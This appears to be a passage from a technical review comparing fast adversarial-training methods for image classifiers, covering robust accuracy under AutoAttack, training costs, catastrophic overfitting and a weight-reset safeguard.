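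Free adversarial training, which replays each batch, and two-step PGD both give the attack more gradients than FGSM, with less computation than full PGD. Neither clearly offers a better trade-off than adding noise to FGSM (N-FGSM). Teymourian and colleagues trained a PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with each method, at 8/255. Accuracy under AutoAttack was 42.23% for free training, 42.30% for two-step PGD, 43.95% for N-FGSM and 46.15% for PGD-10. Two-step PGD had the highest clean accuracy of the four, at 83.78%, nearly five points above N-FGSM. Both free training and two-step PGD can still collapse at larger perturbation budgets, so they still need a remedy for catastrophic overfitting.

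### Over twenty methods under one protocol

Papers on fast adversarial training use different networks, schedules and training lengths, so their results are hard to compare. Pan and Yao reimplemented over twenty methods in one codebase. With each method, they trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs, using three random seeds and no extra data. After every epoch, they measured accuracy under PGD-10 on 1,000 held-out training images, and kept the weights with the highest accuracy.

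The table shows part of their CIFAR-10 results at 8/255.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with weight averaging | 82.4% | 50.5% | 117 min |
| NuAT | 81.0% | 50.1% | 49 min |
| LIET | 80.7% | 50.0% | 43 min |
| FGSM-PGI | 79.7% | 49.9% | 44 min |
| GradAlign | 79.4% | 48.0% | 94 min |
| N-FGSM | 78.6% | 47.8% | 32 min |
| Free training | 75.2% | 44.3% | 33 min |
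| PGD | 85.4% | 44.3% | 116 min |
| FGSM from a random start | 77.7% | 43.1% (±5.3) | 32 min |
| Plain FGSM | 69.2% | 37.3% | 33 min |

GradAlign scored 0.2 points higher than N-FGSM, less than the variation between runs, and took nearly three times as long. LIET and FGSM-PGI scored about two points higher than N-FGSM and took about a third longer. The large spread for random-start FGSM suggests that at least one of its three runs collapsed early.

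The last row reports the weights with the best PGD-10 score, which come from before the collapse. Its robust accuracy is therefore above the zero that FGSM training usually ends at, and its low clean accuracy is typical of a network taken from early in training. Averaging the weights over many batches also helps, because the average can stay robust for several epochs after the current weights have collapsed. When Teymourian and colleagues trained the same architecture with plain FGSM, it had 0.00% accuracy under AutoAttack.

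Testing for catastrophic overfitting adds little computation. A PGD-10 test on 1,000 images after each of 100 epochs takes a million gradients, about a tenth of the 9.8 million that FGSM training uses.

PGD-10 accuracy is also an unreliable measure of robustness when a network's gradients are masked. Kim and colleagues' method, which checks several points along the FGSM step, had 51.5% accuracy under PGD-50 in the benchmark but only 38.3% under AutoAttack. ELLE, a lower-compute way to penalize local nonlinearity, averaged 50.7% under PGD-10 and 32.5% under AutoAttack, where its standard deviation was 25 points. In at least one ELLE run, selection probably picked a network that resisted PGD-10 but few other attacks.

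### Matching the weight averaging

Six of the single-step and free methods in the table match or beat plain PGD training. Pan and Yao also conclude that well-designed single-step methods can match or surpass PGD with much less computation. However, the row with weight averaging shows that the comparison depends on which version of PGD training is the baseline.

Weight averaging keeps a second copy of the network. After every batch, the copy moves 0.05% of the way towards the current weights, and the researcher evaluates the copy instead of the current network. This needs no extra gradients and raised PGD training from 44.3% to 50.5%. Pan and Yao write that they averaged the weights for every method, but they list PGD with and without averaging as separate methods, so the plain PGD result presumably doesn't use it. If so, N-FGSM's 3.4-point lead over plain PGD is the lead of an averaged network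 over one that isn't averaged. When both are averaged, PGD leads by 2.7 points.

The best single-step methods come much closer to multi-step training. On CIFAR-10, NuAT was 0.4 percentage points behind averaged PGD and LIET was 0.5 points behind, and both trained in well under half the time.

The gap can be wider without weight averaging or a long schedule. Teymourian and colleagues followed Wong and colleagues' training recipe and found that PGD-10 beat every single-step method on all four CIFAR-10 architectures they tested it on. A ResNet-18 trained with PGD-10 had 46.46% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 43.96% for one trained with N-FGSM. N-FGSM reached 47.8% in the benchmark, so the training protocol mattered at least as much as the choice between remedies that work.

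NuAT's high ranking in the table also depends on the network. In Teymourian and colleagues' tests, it was the best single-step method on a PreActResNet-18, at 45.90%, but averaged 18.60% on a ResNet-18 and 7.13% on a WideResNet-28.

### Harder datasets and larger budgets

CIFAR-100 has as many images as CIFAR-10 but 100 classes, and Tiny-ImageNet has 200 classes and larger images. The next table gives the benchmark's AutoAttack accuracies on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, again at 8/255.

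| Training method | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | Time on Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with weight averaging | 26.9% | 19.8% | 7.9 h |
| LIET | 26.6% | 19.9% | 3.2 h |
| FGSM-PGI | 26.3% | 19.6% | 3.1 h |
| GradAlign | 25.4% | 17.9% | 10.0 h |
| N-FGSM | 24.9% | 18.8% | 2.3 h |
| PGD | 21.4% | 17.0% | 7.9 h |
| FGSM from a random start | 21.4% | 16.3% | 2.3 h |
| Plain FGSM | 16.6% | 14.9% | 2.3 h |
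| NuAT | 14.4% | 10.2% | 4.3 h |

LIET performed about as well as averaged PGD on both datasets, and its 0.1-point lead on Tiny-ImageNet is within the variation between runs. GradAlign took longer than PGD on the larger images, even though it is meant to be a fast method. NuAT fell from second place on CIFAR-10 to last in this table. Pan and Yao say the rankings are broadly preserved across datasets, which is fair for most of these methods but not for NuAT.

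The benchmark covers only one budget, and a ranking at 8/255 may not hold at 16/255. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained CIFAR-10 networks at every whole-number budget from 1/255 to 16/255. Plain FGSM did almost as well as any other method up to 6/255. The same was true up to 4/255 on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs. At larger budgets, every fast method they tried except GradAlign eventually collapsed. GradAlign also matched PGD-10's clean accuracy, whereas stopping a run before it collapsed often lowered clean accuracy considerably. Adding the GradAlign penalty to two-step PGD kept it from collapsing and improved its robustness at 16/255.

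GradAlign's long training time is therefore easier to justify at 16/255 than at 8/255. But GradAlign doesn't always prevent catastrophic overfitting. On CIFAR-100 with a WideResNet-28, Teymourian and colleagues found that it averaged 7.74% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, with a standard deviation of nearly 11 points, so some runs must have collapsed. They used one published setting for each method throughout, and a stronger penalty might have prevented this. Finding the right strength takes extra training runs, which published training times rarely include.

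### Resetting the weights to their average

If the running average of the weights often stays robust while the current weights collapse, training can return to that average. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* uses this as a safeguard. After each epoch, Pan measures the current network's accuracy under PGD-10 on held-out images. If that accuracy is more than eight points below its best value so far, Pan replaces the current weights with their running average and continues training. Resets must be at least three epochs apart, and a run can have at most five resets.

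The threshold comes from earlier runs. In 600 epochs of training without a collapse, accuracy never fell more than 6.5 points below its best, while in the first epoch of every collapse it fell by at least 9.6. In one run, a threshold of eight points caught the collapse in its first epoch, and the network finished with 50.61% accuracy under AutoAttack. With a threshold of ten, the same run was reset one epoch later, when the average was already damaged, and finished with 7.94%.

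The safeguard can't fix plain FGSM training, because the average eventually drifts along with the weights. Even with resets, plain FGSM reached only 38.34%, about the same as checkpoint selection and averaging in the benchmark. Pan therefore combined the resets with a different single-step method, which trains on the clean image's loss and adds two penalties on the difference between clean and attacked scores: the squared difference for each image and NuAT's nuclear norm. This method takes three forward passes per step, and a run lasted 1.05 hours, compared with 0.7 to 0.8 hours for the strongest two-pass methods and about two hours for PGD.

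Over four runs on CIFAR-10, the combination averaged 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack, with a standard deviation of 0.20 points. This is about the same as averaged PGD (50.49%) and about half a point above LIET. It beat averaged PGD by a quarter of a point on CIFAR-100, reaching 27.15%, and by 0.7 points on Tiny-ImageNet, reaching 20.47%. No reset occurred in the final runs on CIFAR-100 or Tiny-ImageNet, so the gains there came from the penalties, whose strengths Pan adjusted for each dataset by comparing AutoAttack results. Pan also co-wrote the benchmark and LIET, and no independent group has repeated the comparison.

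The evidence for the resets is weaker than the average suggests. Two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without the safeguard and none collapsed with it, but only one of the four runs with the safeguard triggered any resets. The other run that had collapsed before didn't collapse this time, even though it triggered no resets, perhaps because a small change in the sequence of random numbers altered its course. The safeguard wouldn't have detected its earlier collapse, because accuracy on the held-out images had stayed high.

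Four runs are also too few to show that collapses have become rare. If each run collapses with probability $q$, the chance of seeing no collapses in four runs is $(1-q)^4$, which is still 5% when $q$ is 0.53. As Pan acknowledges, the result is consistent with a true collapse rate as high as 53%, slightly above the 50% observed without the safeguard.
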